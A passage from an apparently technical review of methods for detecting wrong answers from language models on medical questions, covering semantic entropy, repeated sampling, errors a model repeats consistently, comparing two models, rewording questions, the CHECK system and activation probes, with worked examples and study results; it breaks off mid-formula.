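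OpenAI now also sells probabilities directly through its Decisions API, which it opened to all customers in October 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*. The developer supplies a question with fixed options, and a version of GPT-6 Luna returns a probability for each. In the rheumatology test, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.876 on the 52 difficult cases, almost the same as GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities. The API can't measure another model's confidence in a paragraph it wrote. A developer could submit the paragraph and ask for the probability that it is correct, but GPT-6 Luna would then be acting as an LLM judge.

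## Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A developer can also look for confabulations by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The wording usually varies even when the answers state the same fact, so a program has to compare meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector for confabulations in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

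### The algorithm

A program sends the same question to the model, usually 10 to 15 times. The answers need some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Near 0, the model almost always picks its most likely token, so the answers would be nearly identical whether or not it had learned the fact. At 1, it chooses tokens according to the probabilities it computed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to measure the spread, and one at 0.1 to serve as the model's actual answer.

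Next, the program groups the samples by meaning. A sample joins an existing group if it and the group's first member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. The program checks entailment in the context of the question, since an answer like "500 micrograms" is only complete when read with a question like "What dose?"

The program then works out each group's share of the probability. If the provider returns token probabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group and divides by the total for all samples. For a question $x$, sampled answers $s$ and groups $C_i$:

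$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{all } s} P(s \mid x)}$$

Farquhar and colleagues adjust $P(s \mid x)$ for length, so that long answers don't count for less. When the provider hides the probabilities, the program simply counts. If $n_i$ of the $M$ samples fall into group $i$, then

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{n_i}{M}$$

Either way, semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

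The version based on counts is called discrete semantic entropy. It works with any chatbot, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the version based on probabilities. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the system withholds its answer.

Suppose a model answers the question about the adrenaline dose 15 times. Nine answers give 500 micrograms, four give 50 micrograms and two give 1 milligram. The shares are 0.600, 0.267 and 0.133, and with base-10 logarithms the discrete entropy is

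$$0.133 + 0.153 + 0.117 \approx 0.40$$

A system with a threshold of 0.3 would withhold the answer, and one with a threshold of 0.6 would show it. The entropy would be the same if nine answers had given 50 micrograms and four had given 500, because the formula does not account for which dose is right.

It is hard to tell how much disagreement a threshold like 0.3 allows, so the table shows some ways that 15 answers could split.

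| Sizes of the groups | Entropy (base 10) | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00 | Shown | Shown |
| 14, 1 | 0.11 | Shown | Shown |
| 9, 6 | 0.29 | Shown | Shown |
| 9, 4, 2 | 0.40 | Withheld | Shown |
| 4, 4, 4, 3 | 0.599 | Withheld | Shown |
| 15 groups of 1 | 1.18 | Withheld | Withheld |

Both thresholds are more lenient than they look. At 0.3, the system would show an answer even if the model gave one dose nine times and another six times. At 0.6, it would show an answer even if the model gave four different doses about equally often. The meaning of a threshold also depends on the base of the logarithm and the number of samples. With natural logarithms, the entropy in the adrenaline example is 0.93.

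### First results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, one of them biomedical. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over word sequences without grouping them by meaning, and 0.698 for asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true.

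One of the biomedical questions was what the protein STARD10 does. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B's answer was that it regulates a growth pathway called mTOR, and its further samples were about the cell's skeleton, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes and the breakdown of fats. A layperson would find each answer plausible and could tell that they were guesses only by comparing them.

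The 0.790 is an average over medical questions, trivia, web searches and school arithmetic, so it isn't a result for medicine alone. The researchers withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. However, the AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model.

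*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) describes a related method that scores each sentence of the original answer by how well it agrees with the other samples. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a survey, lists several ways to measure this agreement, including comparing word sequences, using an entailment model and prompting a language model. Prompting worked best in the original tests but took the most computation. Those tests used 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. The method gives each sentence a single score, even if the sentence is only partly right. For example, "Give 500 micrograms of adrenaline and repeat after 15 minutes" would get one score, although the dose is correct and the interval is wrong.

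### 706 questions about medical images

The most detailed medical test is in radiology. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 images, each with a question. Of the questions, 500 were about the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ or the abnormality, with 125 on each. The other 206 images came from routine examinations, and the models had to name the diagnosis. Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and grouped its own answers by meaning. A trained medical student checked the models' low-temperature answers and passed uncertain cases to two senior radiologists.

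The last three columns below follow from the paper's counts and percentages.

| Model and threshold | Questions answered | Correct | Wrong answers that passed | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no filter | 706 | 51.7% | 341 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% | 170 | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% | 79 | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, no filter | 706 | 54.8% | 319 | – | – |
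| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% | 248 | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% | 158 | 50% | 12% |

Two of these accuracies differ from the published ones. Wienholt and colleagues report 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at a threshold of 0.3, which would mean that 181 wrong answers passed. But their results for the two image collections add up to 341 correct answers out of 499, or 68.3%, which also matches their reported gain of 13.5 points. The published figure probably has two digits swapped. For GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.6, they report 62.9%, but the same calculation gives 65.9%.

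At the stricter threshold, the filter removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but the system then answered fewer than half the questions. Nearly one in four of the answers it still gave was wrong, and a radiologist would see those 79 errors without any warning.

The same threshold had very different effects on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 answered more consistently, so a threshold of 0.3 flagged only half of its errors. Its results at 0.3 look almost the same as GPT-4o's at 0.6. Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each model, which requires questions with known answers.

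The questions about abnormalities were the hardest. GPT-4.1 got only 16 of 125 right (12.8%). At a threshold of 0.6, it answered 75 and got 12 right (16.0%). At 0.3, it answered 31 and got three right (9.7%). The stricter threshold removed 81 of the 109 wrong answers but also 13 of the 16 correct ones, so it did no better than discarding answers at random. With so few correct answers, the drop below 12.8% could be chance. GPT-4o did better at the stricter threshold, with four of 11 answers correct, but most of its answers were still wrong.

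Results for the 206 diagnoses were also poor. At 0.3, GPT-4o answered only 29 and got 15 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 126 and got 69 wrong.

Much of the overall gain therefore came from refusing hard kinds of question. If GPT-4o had answered every question about scan type, plane and organ and refused all the others, it would have answered 375 questions and got 74.1% right, close to the 76.3% it reached with 15 samples per question. Refusing hard questions is sensible, but radiologists most need help with abnormalities and diagnoses.

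On the easier questions, many errors passed the entropy filter because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. GPT-4o got 23 of the 125 questions about scan type wrong, and 18 of those errors passed at a threshold of 0.3. In one case, it wrongly called an image a "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0.

### Eleven specialties and ten models

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared semantic entropy with other confidence scores, including average token probability and stated confidence, on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. Ten open models answered each question ten times, with the options reordered each time. Semantic entropy did best overall, both at separating right from wrong answers and at calibration.

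The models wrote out full answers, but the researchers grouped them by the letter of the chosen option. The results therefore show that disagreement between samples is informative, but not whether a program can correctly group free-text medical answers.

Performance varied by specialty and question type, and the most accurate models didn't always have the most useful entropy scores. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it answered about 51% of the questions correctly but had the best AUROC. On questions about procedures, OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model, but its entropy was the least useful for finding errors.

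A plausible explanation is that a weak model's answers vary across samples when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it may consistently repeat a larger share of them across samples. If so, semantic entropy would become less useful as models improve. The evidence for this is mixed, because s1.1-32B, one of the most accurate models, had the second-highest AUROC.

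### When grouping goes wrong

In the adrenaline example, suppose the program wrongly grouped the four answers of 50 micrograms with the nine answers of 500. The groups would then have 13 and 2 members, the entropy would fall from 0.40 to 0.17, and the answer would pass at a threshold of 0.3. The opposite mistake causes false alarms. If all 15 answers gave the correct dose, but the program separated eight written as "500 micrograms" from seven written as "0.5 mg", the entropy would be just above 0.3 and the system would withhold a correct answer.

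Clinical language offers many chances for both mistakes. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy with perplexity on obstetrics and gynaecology questions. Grouping the answers by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases, but Penny-Dimri and colleagues still consider semantic entropy a valuable safeguard.

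These two findings are compatible. If a program splits correct and wrong answers too finely to about the same degree, entropy rises for both but still tends to be higher for wrong answers, so the AUROC could remain good. But a threshold taken from another study would withhold far too many answers. Grouping that merges different drugs or doses would be more dangerous, because it lowers entropy where the model is uncertain.

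The order of the samples can also change the groups. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, criticise the standard procedure for this. Suppose three answers are "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "STEMI", which is one type of heart attack. An imperfect entailment model might accept "myocardial infarction" as equivalent to each of the others but reject the match between "heart attack" and "STEMI". All three answers then end up in one group if "myocardial infarction" comes first, but "STEMI" can start its own group if "heart attack" comes first. Li and Du's alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups, but they developed it for general short questions, not clinical text.

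Wienholt and colleagues suggest using a separate, clinically validated entailment model, so that grouping doesn't depend on the model under test. Validating it on pairs of clinical answers would again require expert labels.

### What ten samples miss

If a model gives the wrong dose 90% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time, the chance that ten samples all give the wrong dose is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The entropy computed from those samples would then be 0, even though the model sometimes gives the correct dose. With 15 samples, the chance is still about 21%.

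Entropy based on counts tends to be too low because meanings missing from the sample add nothing to it. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the error by comparing estimates from 10 samples with the entropy of 100 samples. They tested five models on four sets of questions. For four of the models, the error was largest on the biomedical set, where questions have up to 15 accepted answers.

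On that set, the mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04, or a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4. This is large if the researchers used natural logarithms, because the highest possible entropy with ten samples would then be 2.3.

The researchers correct for it with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If many meanings have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. With $n$ samples, $k$ observed meanings and $f_1$ meanings seen exactly once, the estimated total number of meanings is

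$$\frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

For ten answers in groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the formula gives $4 \times 10 / 8 = 5$, so the sample has probably missed one meaning. The formula fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. Their correction cut the mean squared error on the biomedical questions to between 0.69 and 0.83.

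A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily find many more errors, because the ranking of the questions stays the same if every estimate is too low by a similar amount. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) introduced another correction, which estimated entropy with the lowest average error in simulations with more possible meanings than samples. A version of it came third among the methods compared at flagging wrong answers from language models.

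### Long answers

Grouping works best when each answer makes a single claim. Two good paragraphs about anaphylaxis will rarely entail each other, because one might mention antihistamines and the other observation in hospital. Nearly every sample would start its own group, so the entropy would be high even if every sentence were true.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting a long answer into separate claims. A language model lists the claims and, for each one, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times. For each question, the program computes the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averages the results over the six questions.

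The researchers tested the procedure on 21 short biographies written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. It found errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Writing the questions was the weakest step, since some missed the point of the claim. The researchers also relaxed the rule for grouping answers, counting two as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

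Checking an answer with ten claims would take about 200 language model calls, not counting entailment checks. The procedure also can't find omissions, because every question is based on a claim in the answer.

### Cost per question

Wienholt and colleagues report that their method costs about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o. Sampling 15 answers cost $0.11, and grouping them cost the other $0.61 because they compared every answer with every other in both directions, which takes $15 \times 14 = 210$ checks. With parallel calls, the method takes about six seconds, compared with three for a single answer.

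At that price, a service that answers 100,000 questions a month would pay $72,000 a month. A physician who spends five minutes on each answer at $150 an hour would cost $12.50 per question, about 17 times as much. Comparing each new answer only with the first member of each group would save money. If all 15 answers agreed, this would take 28 checks instead of 210.

Some methods use less computation by generating one answer and predicting from it what repeated sampling would show. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether entropy will be high or low. Testoni and Calixto used the text that reasoning models write before they answer, counting its tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait". A simple regression on these three counts performed nearly as well as semantic entropy for two reasoning models, but training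 it required questions with known answers.

### Patients with different descriptions

A threshold can also work less well for some patients than for others. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 medical licensing questions. They intended this sentence not to affect the correct answer. Nine models answered each version ten times, and the researchers converted the entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

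They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The table shows the changes after adding that the patient "identifies as heterosexual" or "identifies as homosexual".

| Model | Accuracy before | Change, heterosexual | Change, homosexual | Change in Brier score, homosexual |
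|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 points | −7.2 points | +32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 points | −2.9 points | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 points | −3.1 points | +11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 points | −1.4 points | +6% |

Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from adding any extra sentence, since accuracy also fell slightly when the sentence described the patient as heterosexual. The additional drop for homosexual patients is small for GPT-5.1 but substantial for OpenBioLLM-70B. The percentage changes in Brier score make the effect look larger than it is for the best models, because their starting scores are low. GPT-5.1's score rose by 6% from 0.07.

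The results for GPT-4.1-mini are more worrying for a system that withholds uncertain answers. The model lost 3.1 points of accuracy, but its average confidence fell by only 0.1 points. Its samples agreed almost as often as before, so a fixed confidence threshold would let through more wrong answers for these patients.

The researchers repeated the test with three models on questions without answer options. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points from 69.3% when the question described the patient as homosexual. On the unaltered questions, its average confidence was 90%, about 21 points above its accuracy, and its Brier score was 0.24. A system that ignored the samples and always stated 69% confidence would have scored better, at 0.21. Entropy may still have ranked the answers usefully, but it is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

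In one of these questions, a patient had kidney failure caused by cirrhosis of the liver. GPT-5.1 first gave the correct explanation. After the researchers added that the patient was homosexual, its answer changed to kidney disease caused by HIV. Nothing in the case supported this answer, but the model's confidence stayed high.

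## Errors a model repeats, and what second models and reworded questions reveal

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as recommending routine hydrocortisone for anaphylaxis because most of its training text predates the 2021 guideline. Even if the model gives this advice only 99% of the time, there is an 86% chance that 15 out of 15 samples will contain it. Their agreement shows how likely the model is to give the answer, but the samples don't confirm one another because they all depend on the same training text.

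In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two small Llama models about a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and had suspected Lyme disease, repeatedly changing the order of the answer options. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin, which doesn't share them. A program that looks for disagreement among a model's answers would flag only Llama3-8B.

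### How detectors perform on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues measured how common self-consistent errors are and how well detectors find them. They called an error self-consistent if 15 more samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all matched the first wrong answer in meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. At temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used, the samples would vary more, so fewer errors would qualify as self-consistent.

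Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of errors in larger models. For example, if a small model made 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, a quarter of its errors would be self-consistent. If a larger model made 50 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, the share would be two thirds. A detector that looks for disagreement among a model's own answers would miss most of the larger model's errors, even if it caught every inconsistent one.

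The researchers then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they paired correct answers with either inconsistent or self-consistent errors. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
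| Model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than chance on self-consistent errors. These errors have an entropy near 0 by definition, while some correct answers vary a little between samples, so the detector tends to rank those correct answers as more suspicious. Its failure partly follows from how the test defines these errors. The decline in every other detector, including probes that use the model's internal activations, is more informative.

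These tests used trivia and school science questions, not medical ones, and a language model graded the answers using reference answers.

### Repeated errors on medical questions

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) is the closest medical counterpart. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered a set of US licensing questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A system that showed users only unanimous answers would therefore still show them these errors.

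Wang and colleagues tried to expose these errors by showing the model documents that might support a different answer. Their program prompts the model for search queries to find such documents, retrieves them, and has the model answer eight more times with those documents provided. Unanimous wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for unanimous correct answers. The difference is useful, but about three quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change.

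*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On 200 specialist questions with ten options each, agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.522 for telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper concludes that the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't establish this, because it would also result if the samples varied just as much for right answers as for wrong ones. The model got only 14.8% right on the full set of 500 such questions, not much better than guessing, so both repeated and varying wrong answers are plausible.

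Semantic entropy also detects common misconceptions poorly outside medicine. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. This is better than the results on self-consistent errors alone, probably because some of the wrong answers varied between samples.

Consistency isn't a good reason to trust one model over another. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, check their own work. For example, a model would rewrite a question so that "none of the above" became correct, then try to answer the new version. Models that were more consistent on these checks reproduced physician-confirmed medical mistakes more often, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions.

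That result comes from comparing only ten models, and it was modestly significant (p = 0.036) after the analysis accounted for the small number. Within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on that topic, so it can't be used to detect individual wrong answers. Much of the association came from one of the 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges whether the reasoning is complete. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare this with triage advice that points in the right direction but leaves out a safety warning.

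### Comparing answers from two models

A developer can send the same question to a second model and flag the answer if the two disagree. This can catch an error the first model makes consistently, as long as the second model doesn't make it too. If one model recommends routine hydrocortisone and the other advises against it, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models.

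The second model's own mistakes cause false alarms. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the second gives the same wrong answer to 10 of those. Comparing their answers flags the other 90 errors. If the second model also gets 90 of the remaining 900 questions wrong, the comparison flags 90 correct answers too, and only half of the flags are real. If it got only 18 of the 900 wrong, 83% of the flags would be real.

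Disagreement with a weak second model may be poor evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models label the type of care recommended in the same medical answers. The average kappa between the models was only 0.118. One model labeled nearly every answer as recommending both managing symptoms at home and seeing a doctor. These models were judging answers rather than answering the questions, but the same noise would affect any detector that used them to compare two answers.

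The assumed overlap of 10% is close to what Tan and colleagues found for one pair of models. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This low overlap seems to conflict with the evidence that LLM judges often miss the same errors, and with the test by Pandit and colleagues in which three models all failed to detect about 36% of planted wrong answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig also cite several studies that found highly correlated mistakes among frontier models.

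Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Llama had to repeat an error in all its samples to count toward the 9.6%, so it may have given the same wrong answer occasionally on many other questions. Llama also had to produce the error itself, whereas Pandit and colleagues asked their models to choose between the correct answer and a convincing wrong one, which makes it much easier to share a mistake. Multiple-choice tests also increase overlap by chance. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong will pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they choose at random, but on an open question they could give many different wrong answers.

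The overlap probably also depends on the subject. A gap in trivia knowledge may be unique to one model, but many developers train models on textbooks and websites that contain old treatment protocols. The overlap for outdated medical advice could therefore be well above 9.6%.

### Using a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues used the low overlap to build a cross-model probe, a detector that combines probes on two models' activations. After the first model has written its answer, a second model, the verifier, reads the question and answer once. The verifier doesn't write anything or give a verdict. One probe computes an error score from the first model's activations, $s^{M}$, and another computes one from the verifier's, $s^{V}$. The program combines them:

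$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s^{M} + \lambda\,s^{V}$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, by trying values on validation questions. With $\lambda = 0.5$, if the hydrocortisone answer scores 0.2 on the first probe and 0.8 on the verifier's probe, its combined score is 0.5.

Adding the verifier improved detection of self-consistent errors in every setting tested. Averaged over the four models and two question sets, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets, a situation closer to what a clinic would face.

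Larger verifiers helped more. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama3.1-70B's activations alone reached 0.874, and combining the two reached 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's activations added nothing. This suggests that a hospital could check a commercial model's answers without access to its activations, by running an open model over the text. The hospital would still need labelled medical answers to train the probe, and the verifier may not help with errors that both models have learned.

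### Rewording the question

Rewording a question can reveal an error that sampling several answers to the same question would miss. In the kidney failure case from Testoni and Calixto, a program comparing GPT-5.1's answers with and without the added sentence would have flagged the change, even though the model's confidence stayed high.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. A tester changes the input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as expected, without needing to know the correct output. The answer should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as reordering the options, but the drug or dose may need to change if the patient now has an allergy or poor kidney function.

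Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested changes that shouldn't matter. They gave 11 models 3,154 medical questions in seven versions:

- the original multiple-choice question
- the same question with the correct option moved to position D
- options without letters
- options with Roman numerals
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the correct option
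- an open question without options

They then measured how often a model gave consistent answers to all seven versions (ReCon) and how often it got all seven right (ReAcc).

| Model | Average accuracy | All seven consistent (ReCon) | All seven correct (ReAcc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
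| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 58.0% | 19.2% | 12.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

The difference between the last two columns roughly shows how often the models were consistently wrong. For GPT-5-mini, it is about 5% of all questions, or 8% of those with consistent answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, about 12% of the consistent answers were wrong. Extra medical training didn't reliably help. MedGemma-4B and another medical model, MediPhi-3.8B, scored lower on both measures than the general models they came from, while Llama3-Med42-8B scored somewhat higher than the one it came from.

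The low consistency scores probably exaggerate how often rewording changes a model's medical conclusions. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.1% when "None of the provided options" replaced the correct option, but between 80.8% and 90.6% on the other six versions. Failing that version may reflect a tendency to avoid rejecting every listed option, which GPT-6 Sol also showed in the rheumatology test. The researchers also ran each version only once, and the reasoning models' output involved some randomness, so some answers might have changed even without the rewording.

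ReMedQA is a benchmark rather than a detector that a clinic could use directly. Two of its versions require knowing the correct answer option in advance, and patients don't supply options. Language models also matched the open answers to the original options. On 300 of these matches, people agreed 95.5% of the time.

A developer who can read a model's token probabilities may gain little from rewording yes/no questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested such questions about chest X-rays. Entropy calculated from the token probabilities of a single answer predicted which answers would change under rephrasing, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

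### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

Rewording a question can miss an error that the model repeats, as the example of the pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease shows. The table compares a hypothetical model that recommends amoxicillin with one that keeps recommending tetracycline.

| Change to the question | Expected effect | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | None | Amoxicillin | Tetracycline |
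| Write "due in 12 weeks" instead of "28 weeks pregnant" | None | Amoxicillin | Tetracycline |
| Add a severe penicillin allergy | No amoxicillin | A different drug | Tetracycline |
| Say that she isn't pregnant | The drug may change | Amoxicillin | Tetracycline |

The model that recommends tetracycline passes the first three tests. Its answer doesn't depend on wording, and tetracycline isn't a penicillin, so the allergy doesn't rule it out. The last test only hints at the error. The model gives the same answer whether or not the patient is pregnant, but the correct model may do so too, because amoxicillin can also treat Lyme disease in people who aren't pregnant.

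To tell the two models apart, the tester has to know that tetracycline is risky in pregnancy. A program with that rule could flag the original answer without changing the question. Tests that change relevant facts help show whether a model considers allergies or kidney function, but passing them doesn't mean the first answer was right. Cocchieri and colleagues list such edits among the tests they haven't yet run.

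A model may give the same answer however the question describes the patient, because it relies on cues in the options. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the question and showed three of the models only the options, the models typically still chose the correct one 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### CHECK

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, combine several models' token probabilities in a system called CHECK. Its classifier runs a finished answer through five models and records the probabilities that each assigns to possible next tokens at every point in the text. From these, it computes each model's uncertainty and how much the models differ. The difference between two models' distributions, $P$ and $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

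$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(x_i)\,\log\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose one model gives "50 micrograms" a probability of 0.9 and "500 micrograms" 0.1, while another gives the reverse. With natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. If both models give "50 micrograms" 0.9 and "500 micrograms" 0.1, the divergence is 0 and each model looks fairly certain, even though 50 micrograms is the wrong dose.

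The program summarises these numbers over the whole answer and passes them to a classifier trained on labelled examples. On answers about clinical trials, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 and an accuracy of 91%. About 80% of the examples were factual, so labelling every example factual would have been about 80% accurate. The AUROC was 0.96 on descriptions of diseases and 0.95 on the answer options of licensing questions.

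These scores are very high, but the tests were probably easier than detecting natural errors. The factual training examples came mostly from answers the model wrote with a summary of the trial, and the false ones mostly from answers it wrote with only the trial's title. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise how much information the model had when it wrote the answer. GPT-4o wrote the false disease descriptions on request. On the licensing questions, the classifier ranked the correct option first only 79% of the time, despite its AUROC of 0.95.

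The results for GPT-4o's own mistakes on the licensing questions are more modest. GPT-4o was over 96% accurate on the 30% of answers that the classifier rated least likely to be wrong, and 70% to 87% accurate on the 40% it rated most likely to be wrong. Rerunning those 40% raised overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%, so the classifier can find answers worth a second look, although most of the answers it rated as risky were correct.

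CHECK also depends on an LLM judge. In its database stage, Llama3.3-70B labels answers as supported or contradicted by summaries of clinical trials, and the classifier was trained on those labels. The classifier can run without the judge, but it may have learned the judge's mistakes. The paper's headline result, a drop in hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%, came from giving the model the trial summaries before it answered, not from the classifier. The same LLM judge measured that drop.

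Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can't be expected to catch false facts that models learned in training, and they leave these to the database or to experts. Their choice of models makes this limitation worse, because three of the five are Llama models and a fourth, Nemotron-70B, is derived from Llama. An error learned by one of these four is likely to appear in the others.

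## Error signals inside the model

In tests by Tan and colleagues, probes detected repeated errors better than methods that used only the model's output. A probe computes its score from the model's activations in one pass through the text, without extra samples. It still requires human work if people label its training examples.

### From activations to an error score

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list, partly by using information from earlier tokens, so the "50" in "adrenaline 50 micrograms" ends up with different numbers than the "50" in "room 50". The list for one token after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), this list contains 2,048 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and 5,120 in one with 14 billion.

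After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) argue that this step discards information and that comparing the meanings of sampled answers discards more. In their example, a very small model gave the same wrong answer to a maths question in every sample, although its activation was close to the pattern for uncertain answers. If that also happens in medicine, a probe could find errors that repeated sampling misses.

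In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes to classify medical answers as correct or incorrect. They took 500 US medical licensing questions and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. They gave each question-answer pair to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, followed by "Is this answer medically correct?" Before the model generated any reply, they recorded the activation of the prompt's last token at every second layer. They used 400 questions to train the probes and 100 to test them.

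Training uses logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number in the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the probability that the answer is wrong is

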